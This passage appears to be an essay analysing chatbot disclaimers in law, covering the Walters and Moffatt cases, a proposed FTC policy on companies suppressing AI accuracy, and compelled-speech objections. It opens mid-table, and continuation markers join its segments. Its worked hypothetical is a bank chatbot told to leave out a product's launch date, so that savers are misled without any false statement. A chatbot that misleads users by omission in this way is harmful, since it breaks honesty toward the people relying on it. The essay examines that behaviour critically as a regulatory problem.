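| Those the chatbot marks as uncertain | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| The rest | 920 | 10 | 98.9% |

A warning about a specific answer gives the listener a reason to check that answer. On this reasoning, a general notice should excuse less as chatbots improve, because believing them becomes more reasonable. The best support for the decision in *Walters* is that ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not open the link, and that he had the real complaint. If an employer had asked ChatGPT about Walters and received the same accusation with only the usual notice, OpenAI's case would have been much weaker.

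The FTC's proposal is stricter about disclosure than the *Walters* court was. It would require a company to make clear that it is prioritising objectives its customers would not expect, prominently enough to change those expectations, according to a passage reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The company could not bury this disclosure in its terms of service, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The tribunal in *Moffatt* similarly did not excuse a wrong answer because the correct page was one click away.

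The two approaches partly concern different things, since OpenAI's notices warned about errors, while the FTC wants companies to disclose their aims. But both depend on whether a warning would change what a reasonable person believes. If a vague notice cannot do that in an advertising case, it is hard to see why it should in a defamation case.

Prominent disclosure raises practical and constitutional questions. Arnold & Porter expect companies to ask how often they must repeat a disclosure and how to avoid overwhelming users. Public Knowledge and its partners argue that forcing a company to announce that it has put ideology before accuracy would compel it to profess a belief. They think a requirement to publish system prompts, a company's standing instructions to its chatbot, is more likely to be constitutional because the prompts already exist. They cite a study in which 89% of participants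 supported some such transparency. Published prompts would help an auditor discover that a bank had banned any mention of launch dates, but few savers would read them before asking a question.

The compelled-speech objection hardly applies to a plain fact such as "this product launched last month". That sentence would also tell a saver that the product is new, which a warning about mistakes cannot do. The savings answer contains no mistake, so a saver who heeded the warning and checked the payment record would find that the chatbot was right.

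A regulator could test a warning the same way as the answer it accompanies. Suppose 600 savers read the savings answer, 200 with no warning, 200 with the usual notice, and 200 with the sentence "I don't know how long this product has existed". If 45% of the first group, 43% of the second and 15% of the third then thought the product was more than a year old, the usual notice would have corrected almost no one, and the bank should get no credit for it. The bank should get credit for the specific sentence, but only if the chatbot really lacked the date. If the bank attached that sentence to every answer, savers would probably learn to ignore it too.
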